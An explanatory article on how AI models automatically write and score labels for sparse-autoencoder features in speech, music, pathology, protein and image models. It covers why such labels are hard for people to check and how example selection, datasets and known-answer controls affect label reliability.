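# Reliability of automatic feature labels when people cannot easily check the evidence

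## What a feature label is and what makes its evidence hard to check

A feature label is a short description of what one internal component of a neural network responds to. One label, from a model that generates speech, is "the sound of human laughter." Labels come from interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models work internally. A large model can have millions of components worth labeling, so since 2023 researchers have used other AI models to write many of the labels. These models receive the inputs that activate each component and propose a description.

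The method started on text, where anyone who doubts a label can read a few of the passages behind it. Researchers now also apply it to models of speech, music, tissue images and proteins, where the evidence consists of sound clips, microscope images or strings of amino acids. Few people are able or willing to go through this evidence, so a wrong label easily goes unnoticed.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

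As a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Each position in that list is a neuron. Most neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they become active in contexts that have little in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers therefore turned to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons and seem to correspond better to concepts that people recognize. A feature is a neuron or a direction that someone treats as one unit to explain.

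The usual tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a large set. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, trained SAEs on MusicGen, a model that generates music. Their encoder turns an activation vector x of length d into a longer vector h. A filter P_k keeps the k largest entries of h and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from what remains:

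$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad z = P_k(h), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b until the squared difference between x and its reconstruction is small. Each entry of z is one feature, and the matching column of the decoder matrix is that feature's direction. In the larger MusicGen model, d is 2,048. The widest SAEs had 32 times as many entries, or 65,536 features, with at most 100 active at a time.

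Nothing in this training objective refers to meaning. Many SAE features still turn out to respond to one recognizable thing, but not all do.

### How a label comes about

The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues illustrates the procedure well. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a language model (a token is a word or a piece of one) and recorded where each SAE feature was active. Passages where a feature is active are called activating examples, and passages where it is inactive, shown for comparison, are called contrast examples. For each feature, they gave 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each to a labeler, the AI model that writes the label. They used Llama 3.1 70b, with a prompt that emphasized the active tokens and listed the strength of each activation. One feature's examples included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the labeler described the feature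 as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or a reversal.

A scorer, also an AI model, then tests the label. It receives the label and a mixture of activating and contrast examples, and has to pick out the ones on which the feature is active. If the label is accurate and specific, the scorer should do this well. People who judge examples or labels, called raters, can also do the scorer's job, but at a very different cost. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of machine-written labels at about $200 per million features.

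The procedure goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, May 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be at each token, and the score measured how closely the predictions tracked the real activations. According to OpenAI's announcement, a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. The announcement offered two possible reasons why a short explanation might fail, which a low score can't distinguish: the neuron might represent many concepts at once, or a single concept that humans have no words for.

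### Four ways for evidence to resist inspection

A snippet of 32 tokens is roughly two dozen words. A person can read it in seconds, see which words activate the feature, and compare ten snippets side by side. If the label mentions verbs of return and the highlighted words are about frozen pizza, they can easily see the mismatch. Other kinds of evidence are harder to check, for reasons different enough to need different remedies.

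Checking audio features is slow because a listener has to play clips one at a time, in real time, and remember one clip to compare it with another. Singh and colleagues estimated the listening time for one of their SAEs. If about 1% of its 65,536 features are active, that leaves 655 to check. With ten ten-second clips per feature, one listener would need 65,500 seconds, or 18.2 hours, to hear every clip once without pausing to think.

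One listener is rarely enough, since nobody can then tell a bad label from a bad judgment. Three raters per feature bring the total to 196,500 seconds, or 54.6 hours. If each rater also hears ten contrast clips per feature, it doubles to 109 hours. The 1% was also only an assumption for the sake of the estimate. Singh and colleagues filtered their features, keeping those active in between 1% and 25% of tracks, and the fullest SAE still had 2,344 left. All their SAEs together had 4,697. The same arithmetic, with activating clips only, gives:

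| Features to check | One listener | Three raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 655 (the 1% estimate) | 18.2 hours | 54.6 hours |
| 2,344 (fullest SAE after filtering) | 65.1 hours | 195.3 hours |
| 4,697 (all SAEs after filtering) | 130.5 hours | 391.4 hours |

The last figure is close to ten forty-hour weeks of uninterrupted listening. Their own listening study covered a sample of 400 features for each labeling method. Still, time is the easiest of the four difficulties to deal with, because researchers can pay for more of it.

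Money helps less when reading the evidence takes specialist training. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (June 2026), Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained an SAE on more than 120 million tissue patches from 32 cancer types. The patches that activated a feature most strongly sometimes made its meaning obvious, for instance when they all showed dense sheets of lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell). Often they did not, because the differences that matter for a diagnosis are subtle. So the team built an image generator that redraws a patch while gradually turning up one feature, and relied on expert pathologists to say what had changed.

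Specialists also disagree with each other. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, linked features of an SAE to the tissue patterns that pathologists use to grade prostate cancer. They named 69 of 2,048 features using outlines of these patterns that three pathologists had drawn on each tissue sample. They note that experts often disagree near the boundary between adjacent patterns. A feature that sits on such a boundary may have no settled answer to check its label against.

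Labels for protein features are even harder to check. A protein sequence is a string of letters, one per amino acid. A fragment of insulin, for example, is written MALWMRLLPLLA. Most people would learn little from reading ten such strings, so labels usually come from databases of known proteins or from a language model's description of the proteins that activate the feature most. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, point out weaknesses in both. The language model depends on existing publications about those proteins. Both kinds of label also tend to describe a whole protein, whereas a typical feature in the model they studied is active on only about 1% of the positions in a given protein. A label can therefore be true of the protein without describing the part where the feature is active.

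Automatic labeling has gone ahead even where the evidence is hard to check. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the January 2026 release of the protein model ESMC-6B included a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, all described by a team of GPT-5 agents. They used these descriptions to explain which enzyme class a protein belongs to, and found that the descriptions of the most informative features for each class agreed with textbook biochemistry. This agreement supports the descriptions of a few dozen features at most, all in areas that textbooks already cover.

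Sometimes a listener can hear what the clips share but has no word for it. Singh and colleagues found features for bell-like sounds that waver, for electronic "beeps and boops", and for a single sustained note on any instrument. Each sounds coherent, but music theory has no standard term for any of them. A rater deciding whether "shimmering metallic texture" fits such a feature is partly judging the wording.

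Timbre, the quality that separates a violin from a flute on the same note, is the usual example of a sound quality that is hard to put into words. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) instead measured it by the spectral centroid, which roughly tracks how bright a sound is. Simple classifiers using SAE features placed a sound in the right one of 20 brightness bins only 17% to 46% of the time. For pitch, they chose the right bin 75% to 87% of the time, even with 66 bins. So in these models, timbre was hard to identify even as a number. Human voices may be easier to describe, since everyday language has many words for them, such as gravelly, breathy and raspy.

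In text, the token that activates a feature is usually a readable word or part of one, but a MusicGen token covers about 20 milliseconds of music, which Singh and colleagues call "almost imperceptible". Nobody can inspect that directly, so researchers play longer excerpts. Singh and colleagues ranked tracks by a feature's average activation and used whole clips of around ten seconds, or some 500 tokens each. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, used 40-millisecond speech tokens and cut out one second, or 25 tokens, around the active one.

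The longer clip is audible, but most of its sound is unrelated to the feature. Suppose a feature responds to the first instant of a snare drum hit, and its ten strongest clips all happen to be rock songs. Even a careful listener couldn't tell from these clips alone whether the right label is "snare drum" or "rock music".

### Three questions inside one score

Koriagin and colleagues studied CosyVoice3, a speech generator in which some features respond to the written prompt and others to the speech, so labels for text and sound can be compared within one model. They measured how well a scorer could rank examples using only the label. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a random activating example ranks above a random contrast example (0.5 is guessing). In the layer they examined most closely, labels for text features reached 0.921 and labels for audio features 0.653.

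The audio labels may have scored lower because they are worse, because the audio features themselves are more muddled, or because the scorer is better at reading than at listening. A label's score depends on whether the feature has one meaning, whether the label states that meaning, and whether the scorer can tell.

People can test whether a feature has a single meaning without using a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed a person four snippets that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked which was the odd one out. Across 56 text features, people were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature is interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and tell activating from non-activating examples, even if nobody can put it into words, and the wavering bells meet that standard.

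Whether a feature appears to have a single meaning depends on the categories the checker uses. In the study of the pathology tool *Histoscope*, two pathologists reviewed 38 features that the tool had marked as polysemantic and judged that 32 of them had a single meaning. Most of these captured a tissue structure that occurs in several diagnostic classes. The tool ranked features by how selective they were for a diagnosis, so it marked structures common to several diagnoses as polysemantic.

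A feature with one clear meaning can still have a poor label. One of the MusicGen features responds to hardstyle, a subgenre of techno. The label "electronic music" would be true of every clip that activates the feature, but also of many clips that don't. Directions with less coherent meanings can also get labels that fit about as well as those of trained features. Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, tested label fit and coherence separately on a speech model, with Google's Gemini as the judge. On label fit, where guessing gives 0.50, random directions in the model's activity scored 0.60 and SAE features scored 0.63. On coherence, measured by an odd-one-out test where guessing gives 0.09, random directions scored 0.25 and SAE features scored 0.43. Judged by label fit alone, the random directions would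 have seemed nearly as meaningful as the SAE features.

When evidence is hard to check, people may be unable to tell whether a label is right, and studies seldom isolate this problem. Diwan and colleagues asked crowd workers to match labels to clips. The workers were right 64.4% of the time for features that had passed all the automatic tests and 51.0% for the rest, where guessing gives 50%. The automatic tests clearly pick up something real. But 64.4% could mean that many of the labels are loose, or that the labels are good and the workers often misheard. Noise in crowd ratings is a known problem. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), a study of vision models, had to combine several ratings because single ones were too unreliable.

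AI judges have their own blind spots, which affect which features pass. In the speech study, features that responded to a narrow range of voices made up 19.5% of the candidates but 63.7% of the 684 that passed. They passed about seven times as often as the others. Diwan and colleagues suggest that a voice-cloning model needs a lot of capacity for timbre, and that timbre may be easier for the judge to detect, describe and verify. The need for capacity would explain why many candidates were features of this kind, but it does much less to explain why they passed more often. Much of the difference in pass rates is probably due to what the judge can easily detect.

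A checker's mistakes can also raise a score. Koriagin and colleagues used the same Gemini model to write labels and to score them, and they warn that any systematic hallucination would inflate the results. If the model mistakes breath noise for rain, it will label the feature "rain", make the same mistake on the test clips, and give the label a high score.

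## Choosing the examples the labeling model sees

A labeler that identified every sound correctly could still write wrong labels, because it sees very few examples and they may be badly chosen. Paulo and colleagues showed their labeler 40 text snippets per feature, but audio studies tend to use far fewer. Koriagin and colleagues gave Gemini the five moments when each feature was most active. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, picked four clips per feature from a pool of 118,356.

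### The dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's label can depend on the dataset its examples come from. They fed sentences from different datasets to BERT, a language model from Google, and read the ten from each dataset that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described characters pulling something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each list would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have had nothing in common.

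The team then had annotators judge sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or because they strongly activated a neuron or a random direction in BERT's activity. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Across four text collections, the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns. A pattern among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a meaning. The same effect may explain why random directions in Diwan and colleagues' speech model got labels that fitted almost as well as those of SAE features.

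Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT's activations are arranged. Sentences with similar content get similar activations, and each text collection occupies its own region of the activation space. The strongest examples for a direction are the ones farthest along it within that region, and they tend to be near neighbors with a shared topic, whatever the direction stands for. Outliers make this worse. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from all the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. But the illusion persisted when the team left these sentences out.

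In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that part of the problem seen with BERT's neurons remains with the newer method, SAE features. They labeled and scored SAE features of two language models on four collections: the Pile (a mixture of many kinds of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code. For the smaller model, the average detection score, a measure of how well a scorer tells activating from contrast examples, stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but the scores of individual features changed a great deal. By one measure, the ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random picks would have, although both collections contain general web text. Drawing a new random sample of examples from the same collection changed the ranking about as much.

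The labels' wording stayed similar throughout, at least by automatic measures. Switches as drastic as neuron 221's were probably rare, so much of the instability may come from the examples used for scoring. Still, someone who picks a feature because its label scored well on one draw has little reason to expect the same score on the next.

The dataset also determines which features get a label. Of the 300 features that van der Ben and colleagues sampled from the smaller model, 258 were active somewhere in the Pile sample and 215 in the Wikipedia sample. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features never activated in 10 million tokens of web text, but only 1% never activated in text closer to the SAE's training data. If a feature activates on only a few inputs in a dataset, those inputs may be atypical, and the labeler will then describe them.

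In audio, the most obvious risk is an unbalanced mixture of sounds. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) labeled features of two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT, using 1,000 reference recordings from three speech collections and two collections of everyday sounds. Labels about speech dominated for both models. The team warns that the mixture may be partly responsible, because a feature for a rarer sound can be weakly active in many speech recordings, which bias its label toward speech.

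A labeler given only a few top examples can mistake something common in the dataset for what the feature responds to. Suppose 80% of the recordings in a dataset contain speech, and a feature responds to background hiss, which is equally common with and without speech. The chance that all four of its top clips contain speech is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and a labeler given only those clips would reasonably answer "speech". The chance falls to about 0.01% with 40 clips, or to 6% with four clips from a dataset in which only half the recordings contain speech.

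A label shows signs of this error when it fits the whole dataset about as well as it fits the feature's own examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the work on several datasets. If the label changes, it may still be accurate for one kind of input, but nobody should apply it to other kinds.

### Reducing a clip to one number

To rank clips, researchers have to reduce a feature's activations on hundreds of tokens to one number. They can take the maximum, the mean, or the coverage, which is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Faisal and colleagues multiply the mean by the coverage. For a clip of T tokens with activations z₁ to z_T, their selection score is

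$$r = \mu \cdot c, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t, \qquad c = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } z_t > 0}{T}$$

Two invented clips have 20 tokens each. In clip A, the feature is active on two tokens at a strength of 10. In clip B, it is active on 16 tokens at a strength of 1.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 10 | 1 |
| Mean | 20/20 = 1.0 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
| Coverage | 2/20 = 0.1 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
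| Mean × coverage | 0.10 | 0.64 |

The maximum and the mean both rank clip A first, although 90% of what a labeler would hear in it has nothing to do with the feature. The labeler would probably describe the background instead, giving a label such as "rock music" to a feature that responds to a snare drum. Coverage ranks clip B first, but it ignores activation strength, so a third clip with an activation of 0.05 on all 20 tokens would have a coverage of 1 and rank above both. The combined score for this third clip is 0.05, which ranks it last.

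Faisal and colleagues tested the score on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. For each feature, one AI model captioned the four top clips and another summarized what the captions had in common. The team compared these names with the reference labels of FSD50K, a collection of everyday sounds. They counted a name and a label as a match if CLAP, a model that links sound and text, rated them as similar enough. F1 combines the share of names that matched a reference label with the share of reference labels that matched a name. The combined score reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for coverage alone, 0.42 for mean activation alone and 0.15 for random clips. Experts also listened to the clips for 50 of the names and rated those names 4.29 out of 5 on average.

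Random clips did so badly that the choice of clips clearly matters. But better clips for the same features may not explain the whole gap between 0.60 and 0.45, because changing the ranking rule also changed which features were labeled. Before labeling, the team kept the 5,000 features whose top clips most resembled each other, compared with their bottom clips, and it also used CLAP to measure that resemblance.

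The combined score has a bias of its own. The mean equals the average strength on active tokens, s, times the coverage, so

$$r = s \cdot c^2$$

The score counts coverage twice. To match clip B, clip A would need a strength of 64 on its two active tokens. Clip length also matters, since a dog's bark in a two-second clip scores 25 times as high as the same bark in a ten-second clip that is otherwise silent. The score therefore suits sustained sounds such as rain or sirens. For a feature that responds to a brief sound, such as a door slam or a consonant, the score may be higher for clips in which an only loosely related sound lasts longer.

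For brief sounds, the maximum is probably the better choice if researchers then extract the moment where it occurs. Koriagin and colleagues did this by finding the 20 strongest single tokens and taking the sound around each. Faisal and colleagues did not include this option in their comparison. Without this step, the maximum gives very little information about a recording. When Aparin and colleagues counted a feature as present in a recording if it was active at any point, some features were present in every recording. Yet hardly any feature was active more than half of the time, and most were active less than a tenth of the time.

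### Strongest examples or a spread

Once the clips are ranked, the labeler can be shown only the top of the list or examples from all levels of activation. Paulo and colleagues compared the two approaches on more than 500 text features. They scored every label on 100 activating examples, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 contrast examples. On average, labels based on only the strongest examples scored lower. They were good at ruling out contrast examples but missed many activating ones, and they missed more as the activation got weaker.

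One of their features shows how a label based on the strongest examples can be wrong as well as narrow. Its strongest examples were about buffers, and the labeler described it as something that separates or protects one thing from another. Examples from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character, which suggests that the feature responds at least partly to the spelling. The label about protection got 74% of the test examples right, compared with 93% for a label that covered both groups of words.

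Choosing examples from the whole range of strengths can also fail. Another feature's strongest examples were about food, often leftovers, and the label based on them was right 89% of the time. When the labeler was given examples from the whole range, it missed the food theme and described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for quantity. That label was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

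So neither rule is reliable for every feature, though a spread of examples is the better default for text. Text labels take few resources to produce, so researchers could write a label under each rule and keep whichever predicts new examples better.

For that comparison, the test examples must also come from the whole range. A label that is too narrow looks fine on the strongest examples, so a listener who rates only those won't hear what it misses. Koriagin and colleagues sensibly labeled each feature from its five strongest moments and scored the label on lower-ranked ones. But they had collected only the top 20 moments per feature, so even the lower-ranked ones were among the strongest in the dataset. Their scores therefore provide little evidence of how well the audio labels fit at ordinary levels of activation.

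With audio, a spread of activation levels is also harder to use. Four or five clips can't represent ten levels, and a weak activation may correspond to something a listener can barely detect. A reasonable compromise would be to take a few clips from the top of the range and a few from the middle, and tell the labeler which are which.

### Clip length and image crops

Labels for text features depend little on how much context the labeler is given. When Paulo and colleagues varied the length of their snippets, the scores hardly changed, although they expect 32 tokens to be too short for features that depend on longer passages. One likely reason for the small change is that they marked the active words in each snippet, which showed the labeler where to look however much text surrounded them.

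Sound is harder to mark. Koriagin and colleagues told the labeler in the prompt that the relevant moment was near the middle of each one-second clip. This is approximate, because the start of a sound can't be located more precisely than the length of one of their tokens, 40 milliseconds.

Aparin and colleagues used only the moments when a feature was active, to keep out unrelated sound. Their models divide audio into 20-millisecond frames. For each feature, they took the recordings with the highest activations and kept only the frames on which the feature exceeded 0.1. They joined these frames and divided the result into two-second chunks. A captioning model described each chunk, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, merged the captions into one label.

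This worked for some sounds that nobody had annotated in the dataset, producing labels such as "ringing alarms", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing". An alarm or a guitar is still recognizable after such editing, but a speech sound often isn't. One feature responded to the vowel "A", so its chunks consisted of that vowel from many different speakers. A two-second chunk holds 100 frames, which would be 20 vowels in a row if each lasted a tenth of a second. The captioner mislabeled this as several people talking.

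Another feature responded to the syllable "ba" but was labeled "a man is speaking". The label is probably true but far too broad, partly because the captioner was trained mainly on music and other non-speech sounds. The threshold of 0.1, which the team chose by trial, may also be too low for some features, in which case the chunks fill up with weak and possibly unrelated activity.

Cutting away the surrounding context can also remove what defines a feature. In HuBERT, the same team found one feature for the beginning of speech and one for the end by averaging spectrograms (pictures of a sound's energy at each pitch over time) of one-second windows centered on the active frames. For the beginning-of-speech feature, the energy came after the active moment. A labeler given only the active frames would have had no silence to compare with the speech, and could hardly have told the two features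 apart.

An easy test is to label the same feature from clips of two lengths. If "rock music" becomes "drum hit" when the clips get shorter, the first label probably described the background. If shortening the clips instead turns a sensible label into "several people talking", the clips were probably cut too short.

With images, researchers can show the whole picture and mark the active region, much as they do with text, but how they mark it makes a difference. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) showed an AI model the images that most activated a bird feature, then had it predict which of two new images would activate the feature more. The model was right 67.0% of the time when the active regions had colored outlines and 70.6% of the time when a heat map covered the image. Unlike the outlines, the heat map shows degrees of activation.

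### Contrast examples

Labels like "a man is speaking" persist because nothing in the labeler's evidence contradicts them. If the labeler also received clips of men speaking that did not activate the feature, it would have to find a more specific label.

Gu and colleagues measured how much such contrast helps. They used 1,000 features per image collection and five pairs of test images per feature. The two images in a pair looked very similar overall but differed strongly in how much they activated the feature. The table shows how often the AI model picked the right image for features of the image model DINOv3, with and without low-activation images among its examples. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

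| Image collection | Top images only | Top and low-activation images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NABirds (birds) | 66.3% | 73.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 64.3% | 70.3% |
| Cars | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet (general) | 74.7% | 76.9% |

With a second image model, the gains ranged from 1.7 to 6.9 points. In these tests, the AI model worked directly from the example images. Written labels also improved when the labeler saw low-activation images too, with accuracy on 200 bird features rising from 62.9% to 67.3%.

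The gain was smallest on ImageNet, possibly because its categories are easier to tell apart, as the higher starting point suggests. The contrast images may also be a factor. In a collection of birds, even an image that doesn't activate the feature shows a bird, so the comparison directs attention to details. In a general collection such as ImageNet, the contrast image might show a truck, which reveals only that the feature has something to do with birds.

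Random contrast examples have the same weakness in text. Paulo and colleagues point out that most of their features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random snippet will rarely contain the word a feature responds to. Without that word, the snippet can't show whether the feature responds to it everywhere or only in certain contexts. Koriagin and colleagues took their contrast clips from unrelated features, and they acknowledge that this doesn't test a label against close neighbors. For the hardstyle feature in MusicGen, clips of jazz wouldn't rule out the label "electronic music", but clips of other kinds of techno would.

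Faisal and colleagues identified the four lowest-scoring clips for every feature but used them only to decide which features to keep. They gave the labeler captions of the top four alone, so it had no low-scoring examples for contrast. Adding the low clips would have taken little extra work, but they might not have been very informative. A sparse feature is probably inactive on a large part of the pool, which would make the lowest four an arbitrary pick from the many clips tied at zero.

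Even well-chosen contrast examples can't separate properties that nearly always occur together. One of the bird features was active on images with pale tail feathers and inactive on others, but the images also differed in the tail's pose and prominence and in whether the bird was flying. Gu and colleagues resolved this by generating new versions of the images with the feature turned up, which made the tails whiter.

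## Testing the labeling model on features with known answers

Well-chosen examples help only if the labeling model can interpret them. Researchers can test this by running the model on features whose meaning they already know and counting its mistakes.

Such controls can reveal unsuspected faults. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAE features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. They gave an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, odd-one-out tests with five stretches of protein each. On 20 controls where the answer was simply a particular amino acid, the judge was right 17% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The cause was a 16-token limit on its answers. Raising the limit to 512 tokens brought accuracy to 97%, whereas accuracy across four wordings of the prompt varied only between 85% and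 97%. Without the controls, the team could easily have concluded that the features were meaningless.

### Kinds of error

Testing against known answers also shows which mistakes a labeler makes, and different mistakes need different fixes. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 label 14 directions in the activity of an image model, each representing a known attribute of computer-generated faces. Most labels were right or close, such as "Baldness" for bald and "Christmas/Elf Hat" for a Santa hat.

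However, the labeler labeled red lipstick "Dark/Black Lipstick". It found the right part of the face but apparently misread the color. More examples won't fix this error if the labeler misreads them all in the same way.

The labeling model labeled the headphones feature "Wearing a headset with microphone". If the example images showed no microphones, the model added a detail that was not there, and anyone who compared the label with the images would notice. If the images did show microphones, the label is too narrow, because headphones without a microphone should also activate the feature. The remedy in that case would be a wider range of examples.

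For the dark hair feature, GPT-4.1 wrote the label "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". This names a correlated property, since a hat hides the hair under it. If several contrast images happened to show people in hats, the label was a reasonable inference. Contrast images of blond people without hats would have ruled it out.

A label can also be too broad, like "a man is speaking" for a feature that responds to the syllable "ba". A labeler that gives the same broad label to many unrelated features has a default label. This is hard to notice in a single case because the label is often true. Researchers can look for it by counting how often each label occurs, or by giving the labeler randomly chosen examples, where the right answer is that they have nothing in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators rarely saw a pattern in such random sets, so a labeler that reports a pattern in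 nearly all of them does much worse than people.

### Output neurons

The easiest known answers come from the output layer of a classifier, which has one neuron for each class. *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) used these neurons to test Audio Network Dissection, an early system for describing the neurons of audio models in words. The test clips came from ESC-50, a collection of sounds in 50 classes, such as water drops and toilet flushes.

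The system begins by having an audio model, SALMONN, write a caption for every clip. From then on it works with text alone. To choose a label from a fixed list, it uses a text encoder to turn each caption and each candidate label into a vector. Let d₁ to d_N be the vectors for the captions of the N clips, c the vector for a candidate label, and u the list of the neuron's activations on the same clips. The system computes how well the candidate matches each caption and picks the candidate whose matches best follow the activations:

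$$v_c = (c \cdot d_1, \dots, c \cdot d_N), \qquad \text{label} = \arg\max_c \; \mathrm{Sim}(u, v_c)$$

Sim measures how similar two lists of numbers are. A neuron gets the label "rain" if it is active on the clips whose captions are closest to "rain" and inactive on the others. The comparison uses every clip, not only the few that activate the neuron most strongly.

The system can also write a free description. A language model, Llama 2, summarizes what the captions of the most activating clips have in common, and does the same for the least activating clips. The system then deletes any point in the first summary that closely resembles a point in the second. For example, if none of the recordings contains noise, both summaries will mention how clear the sound is, and the system will delete that point. This step directly targets default labels but may not remove them all, since Wu and colleagues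 still list "clear", "loud", "high-pitched" and "high-quality" as common words in the finished descriptions.

They tested three ways of choosing a label on three classifiers. AST is an audio classifier trained on labeled sounds throughout. The other two are versions of BEATs, both trained first on unlabeled sound. The team then trained all of one version on ESC-50, but only the last layer of the other. The table shows how often the first choice among the 50 classes was correct. Guessing would be correct 2% of the time.

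| | AST | BEATs, all layers trained | BEATs, last layer trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier's own accuracy | 95.0% | 89.75% | 84.75% |
| Matching captions to class names | 100% | 76% | 58% |
| Matching sounds to class names directly | 96% | 74% | 46% |
| Llama 2 choosing a class from the summary | 72% | 52% | 16% |

In the AST column, matching captions to class names gave the right answer for all 50 neurons, so the captions must have contained enough information to tell the classes apart. Llama 2 chose the wrong class for 14 neurons using the same captions, so those mistakes arose later, when it summarized the captions or chose from the list.

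Labels were less accurate for the less accurate classifiers. Wu and colleagues explain that when a classifier misclassifies a clip, its output neurons have the wrong activations, which distorts the match with the captions. A neuron then doesn't fully have the meaning that the answer key assigns to it. But the weakest classifier misclassified only about 15% of clips, while 42% of its neurons got a wrong label, so there is probably another reason as well.

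A classifier chooses the class whose neuron activates most on a clip, but a labeler names a neuron by comparing its activations across clips. Suppose a dog clip activates the dog neuron at 5 and the rain neuron at 2, while a rain clip activates them at 0 and 1. The classifier gets both clips right, but the rain neuron activates most on the dog clip, so a labeler would have to call it a dog neuron. Before using the classes of output neurons as the correct labels, researchers should check that each neuron's strongest clips belong to its class.

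Some of the wrong labels were near misses. The right class was among the system's top five choices every time for the fully trained BEATs and 82% of the time for the other version. The scores in the table are a little high, though, because the team tried five similarity measures for each method and reported the best. Fifty neurons is also a small sample, and even 50 correct answers out of 50 would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of about 7%.

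A perfect score on output neurons is weak evidence that a method correctly labels neurons inside the model. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues switched off all the neurons labeled with a given class and measured how much the classifier's confidence dropped on clips of that class and on other clips. If the labels are right, the drop should be larger for the named class. With the caption-matching labels, which come from a fixed list and had been perfect on AST's output neurons, confidence dropped by 7.18 on the named class and by 7.41 on the others. With words taken from the free descriptions, it dropped by 10.73 on the named class and by 6.83 on the others. So the free descriptions singled out the neurons that mattered for their class to some extent, while the caption-matching labels did not.

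One likely reason is that the right label for an inner neuron may not be on the list. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in image models. Its system starts with the 1,000 class names in the ImageNet image collection. A language model proposes new labels, an image generator draws five pictures for each, and the system keeps the label whose pictures activate the neuron most. On average, a quarter of the labels it found were missing from standard lists. For example, the system first labeled one neuron "pool table", but after several rounds it found that pictures of weightlifting activated the neuron more. A test in which the right answer is always on the list can't reveal this kind of error.

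### Images with recorded attributes

Output neurons exist only for the classes a model can choose, but researchers can build a test feature for any attribute recorded in a dataset. Meissen and colleagues did this with the generated faces, using details the rendering software had stored, such as glasses, hair color and lighting. They trained simple classifiers to detect each attribute from the activity of the image model DINOv3, and used each classifier's weights as a direction to label.

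GPT-4.1 also scored the labels, using up to 100 activating and 100 contrast images for each. The team reported F1 scores, which are high if the scorer picks most of the activating images and few others. Guessing gives about 50%. The true names of the attributes scored 88.2% on average, and GPT-4.1's own labels scored 85.2%. This small difference is less reassuring than it looks because the second average includes the labels for red lipstick and dark hair.

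Meissen and colleagues show why wrong labels can score so well. Suppose the feature tracks the true attribute with an F1 of φ. Suppose also that a share c of the images with the true attribute fit the wrong label, and that the same share of the images that fit the wrong label have the true attribute. If the feature's errors are unrelated to the mismatch between the two, the wrong label's score is

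$$F_1 = c \cdot \varphi$$

With c = 0.95 and φ = 0.93, a wrong label scores 0.88, which is also the average score of the true names. A correct label on a less reliable feature would score the same, so the answer key is needed to distinguish the two cases.

The known answers can also be wrong. The team chose the cutoffs for graded attributes such as hair color by hand. The true names scored below 100%, so some directions didn't match their attributes perfectly, the judge made mistakes, or both. The direction for red lipstick may respond to dark lipstick, in which case GPT-4.1's label was right. Anyone can check this for faces by looking at the images that activate the direction, but checking tissue samples would take a pathologist.

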